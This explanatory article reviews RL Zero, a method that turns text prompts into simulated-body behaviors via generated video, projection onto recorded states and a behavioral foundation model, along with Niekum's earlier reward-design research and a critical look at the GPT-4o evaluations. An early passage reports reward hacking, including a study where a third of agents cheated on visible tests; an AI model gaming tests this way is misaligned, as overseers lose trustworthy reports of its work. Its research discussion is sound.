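# RL Zero by Sikchi, Niekum and coauthors: from language to agent behavior without labeled rewards

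## Niekum's work on specifying tasks, 2010 to 2023

RL Zero is a method for directing a simulated body with plain language. A user types "do lunges", a video model generates a video of the movement, and a stick figure imitates it, although nobody has written a scoring rule for lunges or labeled any examples of them in the simulation. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues first described the method in *RLZero* in December 2024, and a revised version appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and one of the three senior authors, had been publishing since 2010 on task specification, the problem of how to tell a learning agent what people want it to do.

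The usual way to specify a task comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its state is whatever matters about its situation at a given moment, such as where it stands, how much charge it has left and whether the floor under it is dirty. Its actions include rolling forward, turning and switching on the suction. A policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A reward function gives a number for each situation, say one point per gram of dirt collected. The return is the sum of those numbers over time, usually with later ones counting for less:

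G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so a reward affects the choice of policy only through what it adds to that return.

A vacuum cleaner with that reward function could earn a high return by tipping its dustbin onto the carpet and collecting the same dirt again, leaving the floor no cleaner than before. Scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer intended is called reward hacking. It was still a problem in late 2026. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 33% of agents cheated in their first round of work when told that passing the visible tests was enough. However, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models reportedly cheat far less, according to Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats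 on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

### Evolving a reward

Most work in reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Niekum, then a doctoral student at UMass Amherst, asked whether a different reward might teach an agent the same task faster. The idea came from animals, whose drives often relate only distantly to their ultimate goals but still help them learn.

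His test bed was the Hungry-Thirsty world, which Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had devised the year before. It is a six-by-six grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and both stay there for the agent's lifetime. The agent's goal is to eat as much as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Drinking quenches its thirst for one step, after which thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one to the agent's fitness, which measures its true success.

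The obvious reward is that fitness score, but an untrained agent receives only zeros until it has found the water, drunk, crossed the grid and eaten before getting thirsty again. Singh and his coauthors had already found better rewards by brute force, testing a short list of possible values. Their best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being only hungry, so drinking raised the agent's reward well before its first meal.

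Niekum replaced the brute-force search with PushGP, a system that evolves small computer programs. Each program was a candidate reward function, and the search favored programs whose agents reached high fitness across many placements of food and water. The winning reward beat both the obvious reward and the one found by brute force. Both searches used the same two inputs, the agent's hunger and thirst, but PushGP could use any numbers in its rewards, and Niekum attributed its advantage to this finer search. Adding the agent's coordinates as inputs slowed the search until about the tenth generation and then gave a slightly better reward. Adding two or four meaningless random variables slowed it relatively little.

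In June 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector published a longer article, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. They wrote that such a search should be most useful when the agent may face any of several environments, when the environment changes, or when the agent has little time to learn. W. Langdon, who catalogued the article for a genetic programming bibliography, noted that the gain looked slight in the unchanging world but larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents.

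All of this depended on the fitness score. Evolution could pick out a good reward because a computer could measure the agent's true success by counting meals. There is no such count for a task like "do lunges", so somebody has to convey the goal in another way.

### Turning instructions into rewards

By 2019 Niekum was on the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin, where he worked with the language researcher Raymond Mooney and Mooney's student Prasoon Goyal. The practical aim of a grant that ran from 2019 to 2022 was to let novices train robots (Mooney, Niekum and Stone, 2022, *Improving Robot Learning from Feedback and Demonstration using Natural Language*).

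Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) introduced the first system, LEARN, in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They set 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known to be hard for learning agents. In each task, the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and it received +1 for arriving and zero for everything else. LEARN added small rewards along the way whenever the agent's actions seemed to fit an instruction such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

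It did so in two stages. First the researchers trained a neural network to judge whether a sentence fits a stretch of play. The network received the sentence and a list of how often the player had used each of the game's 18 actions, and it produced two probabilities, p_R for "related" and p_U for "unrelated". Then, while the agent was learning a task, the difference φ = p_R − p_U served as a running measure of progress, and the extra reward at step t was

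R_lang = γφ(t) − φ(t−1).

This form prevents an agent from accumulating language reward by going round in circles. When one adds up the discounted rewards over an episode, the intermediate φ terms cancel, leaving only the first and last. Goyal and colleagues proved that any policy that was best under the game's own reward stays best with the extra one, so the sentence can speed up or slow down learning without changing the task.

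After 500,000 steps of training, agents with the language reward had completed their task 1,529 times on average, against 903 times for agents without it. The paper reports this as a 60% improvement, although its own averages work out at 69%. Learning was significantly faster on 11 of the 15 tasks, significantly slower on one and no different on three. Workers had described the slower task with sentences such as "Jump once then down". LEARN had trouble with the word "jump", probably because players tend to jump and move sideways at once and people use the same word for both. More generally, a count of actions doesn't record their order or the objects involved, so the network could make little use of "go towards the ladder".

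LEARN also needed people to label the game. The researchers cut 2,708 three-second clips from 20 recordings of human play and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write an instruction for each. Three workers saw each clip. After the researchers removed useless answers such as "Good game!", 6,870 descriptions remained, many of them misspelled and some barely relevant. Another game would have needed its own set of labels.

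*Zero-shot Task Adaptation using Natural Language* (Goyal, Mooney and Niekum, 2021) next combined language with demonstrations. The agent receives a demonstration of one task and a sentence describing how the new task differs, for example that the third step should put a green block on the top shelf instead of the middle one. It needs both to work out the new task. The system, LARVA, predicts a picture of the goal from the demonstration and the sentence, then scores other states by how closely they resemble that picture. The setting was a toy organizer with three shelves and six positions, where moving an object takes a single action and there is no motor control to learn.

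LARVA identified the right goal in 97.8% of new tasks when the sentences came from fixed templates. Its accuracy fell to 75.7% with paraphrases by human workers, partly because about 15% of the paraphrases were ambiguous or uninformative. A version without the sentence scored about 20%, and one without the demonstration about 4%. LARVA also generalized fairly well to combinations absent from its training data. When the researchers excluded every red box from training, it still succeeded on 87.6% of the templated tasks with red boxes and 62.4% of the paraphrased ones.

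"Zero-shot" in the title means that the agent gets no demonstration or reward for the new task, but the system still learned from labels. Training used 33,000 examples from the same toy organizer, each containing a demonstration, a sentence and the correct goal state. When the researchers stopped training the goal predictor directly on the correct goal states, success fell to 20.0% on templates and 2.7% on paraphrases. Goyal and colleagues listed the need for so much data as a limitation and suggested that vision and language encoders trained elsewhere could reduce it on more realistic tasks. A successor, *Language-guided Task Adaptation for Imitation Learning* (2023), addressed the same problem and illustrated it with navigation.

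### How experts write rewards

Language would matter less if specialists could write good reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox, Niekum and three coauthors went back to the Hungry-Thirsty world to test whether they can. They began with a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. A designer who works this way tries a reward, watches the agent, adjusts the numbers and tries again, and may end up with a reward that suits one learning algorithm and little else. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorized its training data.

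In their version of the world, an episode lasts 200 steps, and true success is again the number of steps without hunger. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. In the computational experiments, they trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then repeated this with other discount factors (γ) and learning rates. The ranking of the reward functions changed greatly between these settings, whereas it should have stayed roughly the same if some rewards were simply better than others. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward function led to roughly 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training when γ was 0.8, and to fewer than 13,000 when γ was 0.99.

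Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, five of the six pairs of algorithms showed weak or no correlation, and only PPO and A2C reached 0.25. They were also the only pair to share a best reward, which was the plain measure of success. Booth and colleagues list Niekum's 2010 search among automated methods that usually fix the reward before tuning everything else, and they suggest that searching for both together may work better.

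For the second half of the study, the researchers observed 30 people they called experts. They used the term loosely, since a thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify, and 17 of the participants were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry-Thirsty task while thinking aloud, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 struggled so much with the six-by-six grid that the researchers gave the remaining 18 a four-by-four one.

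To check a reward function, the authors computed the best policy under it and compared that policy's success with the best achievable. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the participants' reward functions passed, but only 47% passed when the two lay in opposite corners. The other 53% failed to specify the task, even though participants had only four numbers to set. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) overfit, and those 15 were half of all participants. The authors counted someone as overfitting if a reward that the person had tried and dropped did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with the algorithm DDQN in favor of one that scored 1,031.

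The transcripts suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. One gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1.0 for being both, 0.3 for being hungry only and −0.35 for being thirsty only. The ranking looks sensible, but an agent maximizes total reward. The best policy under this reward is never to eat, because the agent can stay at the water and collect 0.3 at every step by drinking, whereas a trip to the food risks repeated −1.0s on the way back. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up. One of them warned against any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, yet assigned it 0.5, and that reward function failed when food and water were far apart.

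The study covers one small world and 30 people, many of them students. Still, the task was far simpler than anything a robot does. Although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain measure of success, all but one participant added to it, and a behavior such as a lunge has no plain measure of success.

### From reward design to RL Zero

Niekum argues on his Future of Life Institute profile page, *Scott Niekum*, that fixes after the fact will probably not cover every alignment problem, and that many are best dealt with while people are still designing the system. By the time the harm shows, he writes, it will be too late to change the underlying technology or the habits of the field. The description of his alignment course, *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026), contrasts standard machine learning, which assumes that somebody supplies the objective, with alignment research, which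 studies how hard it is to specify or learn one. The course has one class on reward hacking and another on reward design.

Both strands of the earlier work appear in the opening argument for RL Zero. Sikchi and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues for the point that even an expert's reward function may not match the true task. They cite the 2021 paper by Goyal and colleagues as an example of the labor-intensive alternative, in which people collect behavior in the agent's own environment and annotate it with language. They argue that this is impractical to scale because someone would have to describe the agent's whole range of behavior in words and then start again in every new environment. RL Zero connects words to movement using models that other groups had already trained on internet video and images, much as the 2021 paper had suggested.

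## How RL Zero turns a sentence into a behavior

Walker is a simulated body with a torso and two legs that moves in a two-dimensional world viewed from the side. Given the prompt "do lunges", RL Zero generates a video of the movement, replaces each frame with a matching situation from Walker's past experience, and then picks a policy that favors those situations. Sikchi and colleagues call these steps imagine, project and imitate. The researchers do all the training before the prompt arrives.

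### Before the prompt

The preparation starts with collecting data. Walker's state is 24 numbers for the positions and velocities of its joints, and its action is six numbers between −1 and 1. Sikchi and colleagues let an agent explore with this body for five million steps, split into 5,000 episodes of 1,000. The agent had no task and was rewarded only for novelty. In the technique they used, random network distillation, one neural network learns to predict the output of another, fixed one. Its predictions are poor in states the agent has seldom visited, so the size of the error can serve as a reward for going somewhere new.

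The researchers then use this recording to train a behavioral foundation model (BFM), a single model that holds many policies for one environment. A vector z, here 128 numbers long, identifies each policy. They train the model with Forward-Backward, an algorithm Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021).

Forward-Backward is built on the successor measure. Put Walker in state s, have it take action a, and let it follow some policy π from then on. The successor measure M gives the expected time it will spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy that drops Walker on its back and leaves it there has a large M for lying states and almost none for upright ones, whatever the task may be. Anyone who later supplies a reward function r can work out the policy's expected return by multiplying the time in each state by the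 reward there:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

A table of M for every policy, starting point and destination would be impossibly large, so Forward-Backward approximates it with two neural networks. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a vector z, and its output summarizes where policy z leads from there. The backward network B takes a destination, and its output summarizes the ways of reaching it. Both outputs are vectors of 128 numbers, and multiplying them number by number and adding up the products gives the estimate:

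M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the recorded data in state s′. In each state, policy z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z. To see why, put the approximation into the formula for Q:

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·[Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′)].

The part in brackets is a vector of 128 numbers, the average of B times the reward over the data. Setting z to that vector makes Q equal to F(s, a, z)·z, which policy z maximizes. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own Q-values is optimal, so this z gives the optimal policy for r. Touati and Ollivier proved that this holds for every reward function if the approximation is exact, and that small errors in the approximation reduce the return only slightly.

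The policies depend on F, and F has to predict where those same policies lead, so both must be learned together. Each update uses a random z, a recorded step from one state to the next, and an unrelated recorded state as the destination. It adjusts the networks so that the predicted time at the destination, starting from the first state, matches the discounted prediction from the next state plus any arrival on the step itself. The calculation uses no reward. Walker's actions are continuous, so a program cannot compare them all. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, trained an additional network to output the best action.

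### From a reward to a policy

Another way to look at the same model will be useful for the lunges. Give each state a vector of features φ(s), and let z stand for the reward function

r(s) = φ(s)·z.

The BFM holds a policy for each reward of this form. For any other reward, one looks for the z whose φ(s)·z comes closest to it across the recorded states. This is ordinary linear regression, and the solution is

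z = (E_ρ[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E_ρ[φ(s) r(s)],

where E_ρ means the average over the data. The inverse matrix corrects for features that differ in scale or tend to rise and fall together. Forward-Backward training includes a penalty that pushes this matrix toward the identity, which makes the features orthonormal under the data. Each feature then has an average square of 1, and the product of any two different features averages zero. The correction disappears, leaving

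z = E_ρ[φ(s) r(s)].

This is the same average as before, because B supplies the features and φ equals B once those features are orthonormal. To make Walker hold its torso high, someone could multiply the features of each state in a recorded sample by the torso's height, average the results, and run the policy with that average as z. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so only the direction of z matters. On their project page, Sikchi and colleagues draw the policies as points on a sphere.

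A vector of 128 numbers cannot describe every reward. Touati and Ollivier point out that any part of a reward uncorrelated with B counts as zero, and that fine local detail tends to blur, so a reward for one exact pose may become a reward for roughly that pose. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) traces this "reward blurring" to the linear relation between rewards and z, and proposes a nonlinear alternative. A BFM also depends on its exploration data. If Walker never bent its knees during those five million steps, the model would have little data for learning lunges.

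### Imagine

RL Zero has no reward for lunges, so it has to get from the sentence to z another way. It first makes a video with a generator that Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) built for their system, *GenRL*. The generator relies on InternVideo2, an existing model with about a billion parameters that turns either a sentence or an eight-frame clip into an embedding. InternVideo2 was trained on internet video to give sentences embeddings near those of the clips they describe. It cannot generate images, so GenRL adds parts that turn its embeddings into pictures of Walker.

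One of these is a world model, a neural network that learns how an environment looks and changes. It compresses each picture into a short code, predicts the next code from the current one and the agent's action, and can turn codes back into pictures. Mazzaglia and colleagues trained it for Walker on 2.5 million observations, with one million from exploration and 500,000 each from agents learning to stand, walk and run. The data has no captions or reward values.

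A second network, the connector, translates InternVideo2's embeddings into the world model's codes. Its training needs no captions either. The researchers take a clip from the recordings, compute its embedding with InternVideo2 and its codes with the world model, and train the connector to predict the codes from the embedding.

InternVideo2 places the embeddings of sentences and clips in somewhat different regions even when they match, so a connector trained on clips handles sentences badly. The usual remedy is to learn a correction from captioned clips, but Mazzaglia and colleagues had none. Instead, they added random noise to the embeddings of clips and trained a third network, the aligner, to recover the originals. At test time, the aligner treats the embedding of a sentence as a noisy embedding of a clip and moves it to where a matching clip would probably be. On Walker, GenRL scored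 0.75 with the aligner and 0.19 without it, on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is an expert.

For "do lunges", RL Zero computes the sentence's embedding, makes 32 copies, passes them through the aligner and attaches a frame number to each. The connector and world model turn these into a sequence of 32 codes, which the decoder draws as 32 frames of a Walker-like figure doing lunges. InternVideo2 leans toward human actions, and Mazzaglia and colleagues found that naming the body in the prompt sometimes helped, so they used "spider running fast" to make a four-legged agent run. For Walker's lunge, they used "lunge pose".

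GenRL trains a new policy for every prompt. The agent practices inside the world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and receives a reward at each step for how closely its code resembles the corresponding code in the target video. If the prompt is to run and the agent starts on the ground, an eight-frame target may end before the agent has stood up. GenRL therefore slides the target along the agent's trajectory, finds the best match and scores the remaining steps from there. Training the world model and its connections to InternVideo2 took about five days on the researchers' hardware, and each prompt took up to five more hours. RL Zero keeps the video generator but replaces the training for each prompt with the two steps described next.

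### Project

RL Zero replaces the generated frames with the most similar real observations from the exploration data, because the BFM cannot use the frames directly. The BFM works with Walker's 24 joint positions and velocities, which a picture does not contain. The frames can also be blurry or show movements that the simulator's physics would not allow.

It measures similarity with SigLIP, another existing model, which turns images and text into embeddings. If e(i) is the embedding of a generated image i and e(o) that of a recorded observation o, their cosine similarity is

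e(i)·e(o) / (|e(i)| |e(o)|).

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. RL Zero searches the recording for the observation with the highest value.

RL Zero compares short stacks of consecutive frames because a single frame may not show which way the body is moving. A picture of Walker with its front knee half bent, for example, looks much the same whether the body is sinking into a lunge or rising out of it. The recording stores the state that goes with each observation, so once RL Zero has found the matching stretch, it does not need to estimate the body's position or speed from the pictures.

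The 32 frames of lunging become a list of body states that Walker actually reached during exploration. These states may come from different episodes, and Walker may have no way of getting from one to the next, so RL Zero does not play the list back. A YouTube video of a person can also replace the generated video at this step.

### Imitate

The final step treats the projected states as a demonstration. Let ρ^E be their distribution, with E for "expert", so that each of the 32 states has a share of 1/32 (more if it appears twice). Let ρ^π be the visitation distribution of a policy π, which records how often the policy visits each state, again with later visits discounted. Imitation by distribution matching means finding a policy for which ρ^π is close to ρ^E. Sikchi and colleagues measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

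KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

which is zero only when p and q are identical.

One could search for the best z step by step, but the paper's Theorem 1 turns the problem into one of rewards, which the BFM can solve directly. The proof brings in the distribution of the exploration data, ρ:

log(ρ^π/ρ^E) = −log(ρ^E/ρ) + log(ρ^π/ρ).

Now average both sides over the states that the policy visits. The left side becomes KL(ρ^π, ρ^E). The first term on the right becomes −J(π, log ρ^E/ρ), where J(π, r) is the policy's average reward under r, which equals its expected return apart from a constant factor. The last term becomes the divergence of the policy's states from the data:

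KL(ρ^π, ρ^E) = −J(π, log ρ^E/ρ) + KL(ρ^π(s), ρ(s)).

So far nothing is approximate. The reward log(ρ^E/ρ) is positive in states that are more common in the demonstration than in the data, and negative in states that are less common. The theorem then replaces the last term with a divergence over states and actions together. This can only be larger, because it also counts how far the policy's choice of actions departs from the choices in the data:

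KL(ρ^π, ρ^E) ≤ −J(π, log ρ^E/ρ) + KL(ρ^π(s, a), ρ(s, a)).

The authors keep the reward and drop the last term. When a policy learns from a fixed recording, such a term usually stops it from relying on untried actions, whose effects are unknown. Sikchi and colleagues argue that the BFM doesn't need this protection because its training on the recording already limits it to behavior that the data support. That leaves an ordinary reward, for which the BFM supplies z = E_ρ[φ(s) log(ρ^E(s)/ρ(s))].

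This formula still requires an estimate of ρ^E/ρ. Getting one means training a discriminator, a network that learns to tell demonstration states from other recorded states, and that training can be unstable. RL Zero avoids it with a shortcut from Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, which leaves out the logarithm and uses ρ^E/ρ itself as the reward. The data distribution then cancels:

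z = E_ρ[φ(s) ρ^E(s)/ρ(s)] = Σ ρ(s) φ(s) ρ^E(s)/ρ(s) = Σ ρ^E(s) φ(s) = E_{ρ^E}[φ(s)].

So z is the average of the features φ over the 32 projected frames, and RL Zero runs the policy corresponding to that z. The average is enough only because the features are orthonormal. Otherwise, it would have to be multiplied by the inverse matrix from the regression.

Leaving out the logarithm is a heuristic. It preserves the ranking of the states but changes the gaps between their rewards. The Hungry-Thirsty experiments showed that a sensible ranking does not guarantee a sensible best policy, but in the paper's tests, the versions with and without the logarithm performed almost equally well.

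An average also ignores the order of the frames. Pirotta and colleagues did not find this a problem because their states included velocities. Walker's states do too, so sinking into a lunge and rising out of it are different states with different features. Where order does matter, Pirotta and colleagues suggest training the BFM on pairs of successive states.

### A two-state example

The dropped term has another effect, which a made-up example (not one from the paper) can show. Suppose that there are only two states, A for standing upright and B for the bottom of a lunge, and that the agent can stay in either or switch at will. The demonstration spends half its time in each. The exploration data contain A 80% of the time and B 20%. The shortcut then gives these rewards:

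A: 0.5/0.8 = 0.625
B: 0.5/0.2 = 2.5

The BFM can represent them exactly. For example, the features φ(A) = (1.118, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 2.236) are orthonormal under these data. Averaging the features over the demonstration gives z = (0.559, 1.118), so φ(s)·z is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, which are the correct values.

An agent that divides its time equally, as in the demonstration, averages 1.56 per step, while an agent that stays in B earns 2.5. The best policy under this reward is therefore to go down into the lunge and stay there. Restoring the logarithm does not change this, since the rewards become −0.47 and 0.92 and B's is still higher.

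The exact equation keeps the divergence over states, which restores the 0.5/0.5 split. For an agent that always stays in B, the average reward is 0.92 and the divergence from the data is 1.61, so KL(ρ^π, ρ^E) is 1.61 − 0.92 = 0.69. For an equal split, both numbers are 0.22, so the KL is zero, its lowest possible value. The version in Theorem 1 would also discourage staying in B, but it adds a penalty for choosing actions unlike those in the data, so its best policy could fall somewhat short of an equal split.

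The authors' reason for dropping the term does not remove the difficulty, because limiting which states and actions a policy can use does not determine how often it should use them. One recorded state in five is B, so a policy that stays in B is still within what the data support.

Walker is less prone to this than the example suggests. In many of the states in a video of lunges, the body is moving, and it can't stay in a state whose velocities aren't zero. It may have to keep going up and down to keep collecting those rewards. The blurring of rewards also makes a single pose less likely to stand out so sharply. But the shortcut doesn't require the policy to divide its time as the video does.

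Pirotta and colleagues also describe a method that follows the demonstration more literally. At every step, it changes z to aim for a state slightly further along in the demonstration (ten steps ahead in their experiments). It can reproduce behavior that does not come from maximizing any fixed reward, such as cycling through a series of states, but it copies one trajectory and may not be able to continue past its end. RL Zero uses a single z throughout, so in effect it infers a reward from the video of lunges and has Walker maximize that reward, even if the result does not match the video exactly.

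## What the experiments of 2024 and 2025 found

No formula can check whether Walker's movement looks like a lunge, so Sikchi and colleagues used another AI model to assess it visually. They wrote 25 prompts for four simulated bodies: seven for Walker and six each for Quadruped (a four-legged body that moves in three dimensions), Cheetah (a two-legged animal seen from the side) and Stickman (a flat human figure). Each method produced 125 behaviors, five per prompt with different random seeds.

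The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. It received the prompt and two videos in random order, one from the method under test and one from a fixed baseline. It had to compare them in one sentence and then answer A or B, with no ties allowed. A method's win rate is the share of the 125 comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred its video, so a method no better than the baseline should score about 50%. A win means that the behavior fitted the prompt better than the baseline's did, but the agent may still have failed to do what the prompt asked.

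GPT-4o saw only part of each 1,000-step episode. The researchers kept every eighth frame and showed it the first 64 of those, which cover about half the episode. Elsewhere they give the span as 256 steps, which would be about a quarter.

### Similarity as a reward

The baseline and three of the rival methods turn language into behavior more directly. SigLIP can compare an image with text as well as with another image, so these methods can use the cosine similarity between its embeddings of the last three frames and the prompt as a reward.

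With the prompt "do lunges", the agent receives a higher reward at each step the more its image resembles a lunge. The researchers calculated this reward for the whole exploration recording and trained a policy on it, with no further practice in the simulator. One baseline used TD3, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and favors the action with the highest estimate. TD3 can greatly overestimate the return from actions that aren't in the recording. Another baseline used the same rewards with IQL, an algorithm designed to avoid that error.

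Two more baselines replaced SigLIP with InternVideo2, so the reward at each step also depended on earlier frames. That should help with a prompt such as "walk like a human", since it is hard to tell from a single frame of a body in mid-stride whether it is walking.

| Method | Source of the reward | Wins out of 125 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Image and sentence (SigLIP) | 64 | 51.2% |
| TD3 | Video and sentence (InternVideo2) | 50 | 40.0% |
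| IQL | Video and sentence (InternVideo2) | 56 | 44.8% |
| GenRL | Generated video | 96 | 76.8% |
| RL Zero | Generated video, projected onto real states | 104 | 83.2% |

The December 2024 paper compared RL Zero only with the similarity methods, and GPT-4o preferred the best of those to the baseline only 51.2% of the time. A gap of 40 wins would almost never arise by chance. The video-based rewards did worse than the image-based ones, despite the extra context.

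RL Zero won all five comparisons for lunges on both Walker and Stickman, while IQL with image rewards won four on Walker and none on Stickman. RL Zero also won all five for Walker's "run like a human" and Cheetah's "jump on back legs and backflip". Its worst results were for Quadruped's "lie still" and Cheetah's "lie down", where it won two of five. For "crawl like a worm", it won three and IQL with image rewards won four.

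### The comparison with GenRL

The 2025 version added a much stronger rival, GenRL, which is also the source of RL Zero's video generator. GenRL won 96 comparisons against the TD3 baseline, and RL Zero won 104. GPT-4o never compared the two methods' videos directly.

A standard test for two proportions shows how much an eight-win lead is worth. Together the methods won 200 of 250 comparisons, or 0.8. If both had that same underlying win rate, the standard error of the difference between them would be

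√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/125 + 1/125)) ≈ 0.051.

The observed difference is 0.832 − 0.768 = 0.064, or about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2).

Even this test assumes that the comparisons are independent, which isn't fully true. Each prompt was used for five comparisons, and both methods faced the same baseline. Counting by prompt avoids the first problem. RL Zero had more wins on ten prompts, GenRL on six, and they tied on nine. A sign test on the 16 prompts without a tie gives a p-value of about 0.45. On Quadruped the two methods had 24 wins each, and RL Zero's whole lead on Walker came from "crawl like a worm", where it won three times and GenRL never won. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that RL Zero produces better behavior than its rivals. The win counts support that conclusion for the similarity methods but not for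 GenRL.

The difference in speed is much clearer. RL Zero needs about 25 seconds to produce a policy for a new prompt, while GenRL trains for three to five hours on an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor, roughly 430 to 720 times as long. RL Zero spends most of the 25 seconds searching the recording for matching frames, and Sikchi and coauthors expect that a database designed for this would shorten the search. These times exclude preparation, which takes longer for RL Zero because it needs a BFM as well as the video generator from GenRL. The speed therefore matters most to someone who wants many behaviors from the same body.

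### How reliable is the judge?

Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that the obvious measure would be to ask people whether the behavior matches what they expected from the prompt. They used GPT-4o instead, saying that earlier work had found that such models' judgments correlate with people's, "up to 79.3%". That number comes from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, by Dongping Chen and colleagues (2024), and is the share of pairwise judgments by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, that human annotators accepted on review, not a correlation. The judgments concerned answers to questions and instructions about still images, not videos of moving bodies. When Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4V's choices with choices people had made themselves, the two matched 77.3% of the time without ties and 63.6% with them.

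*BrowserArena* (2025) tested GPT-4o itself, asking people and models to compare AI agents at work on websites. GPT-4o agreed with the original human verdict on 68% of 25 tasks when it had both a written log and an animation of each agent's steps. The majority vote of a second group of people agreed about as often, at 63%. With the animations alone, GPT-4o's agreement fell to 48%. The sample is small, and judging work on websites differs from judging movements such as lunges, but GPT-4o had no written log in the RL Zero tests either.

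*NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match, since it tested vision-language models as judges of human movement that other systems had generated from text. The models' agreement with human evaluators, measured by Cohen's κ (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), was 0.70 for coarse criteria but only 0.10 for judgments about particular body parts. A judge like this could probably tell a lunge from a handstand, but might miss which leg was in front. Two of Quadruped's prompts, "walk using three legs" and "balancing on two legs", depend on this kind of detail, and RL Zero won all ten comparisons on them.

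Random judging errors by GPT-4o would pull every win rate toward 50%, so they can't explain RL Zero's 83.2%. A consistent preference, such as one for livelier movement, could raise one method's score, and only human judges could rule that out. Readers can watch sample behaviors on Sikchi and colleagues' project page, which includes weak results for prompts such as "lie still" as well as successes.

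### The second measure

In the 2025 paper, the researchers also scored each behavior without a judge. For each prompt, they trained a discriminator to estimate the ratio ρ^E/ρ, then summed this ratio over the states a policy visited. RL Zero averaged 295, GenRL 246 and the best similarity method 149. They report that RL Zero's improvement is statistically significant under a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the scores.

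But ρ^E/ρ is the same substitute reward that RL Zero uses to choose its policy, and the projected states come from RL Zero's first two steps. The measure shows that the BFM maximizes this reward well, but not whether the reward suits the prompt, since a policy that faithfully copied a bad video would also score well.

The two measures sometimes rank the methods differently. For Stickman's lunges, GPT-4o preferred RL Zero to the baseline all five times, but the baseline had the higher return, 250 against 191. The average returns also depend heavily on a few prompts with large returns. For Stickman's "plank", RL Zero scored 884 and GenRL 391, which accounts for about 40% of the difference between their averages. GPT-4o preferred RL Zero's plank to the baseline's in only three of five comparisons.

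### Copying videos

In the second set of experiments, the researchers skipped the generator and gave RL Zero 17 video clips, some from YouTube and some made by AI. Ten were for Stickman and seven were for HumEnv, a three-dimensional human body with 358 numbers in its state and 69 in its action. Others had already trained a BFM for HumEnv on recordings of human movement. GPT-4o received frames from the original clip instead of a written prompt.

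The baseline was SMODICE, an imitation method from 2022 that can learn from a demonstration without a record of its actions. It received the same projected states as RL Zero but had to train a new policy for each clip. RL Zero won 40 of 50 comparisons on Stickman and all 35 on HumEnv.

Most of the Stickman clips show held positions, such as a high plank or front splits. These suit a method that averages features over frames, because the order of the frames matters little. Even so, RL Zero won only one of five comparisons for the downward-facing dog, a yoga pose with hands and feet on the floor and hips in the air. It won two of five for a backflip position and three for Warrior III, a balance on one leg. SMODICE had the higher matching return on only these three clips. RL Zero won all five comparisons for the downward-facing dog with one leg raised.

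RL Zero's perfect score on HumEnv is partly due to a weak baseline, SMODICE. SMODICE's matching return was below 1 on four of the seven clips (a cat doing a handstand, a cartwheel, lying crunches and a plank), while RL Zero's was about 200 on all seven. Sikchi and colleagues left out GenRL because it needs a world model and they had none for HumEnv. That reason doesn't apply to Stickman, where they had already tested GenRL with written prompts.

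### Changing the parts

Three further tests each changed one part of RL Zero, with the same judge and baseline. Removing the video hurt performance most. In this "imagination-free" version, a small network maps the prompt's embedding directly to the vector z. To train it, the researchers ran the BFM with random z's, cut the resulting videos into eight-frame clips, computed an InternVideo2 embedding for each clip, and taught the network to predict z from that embedding.

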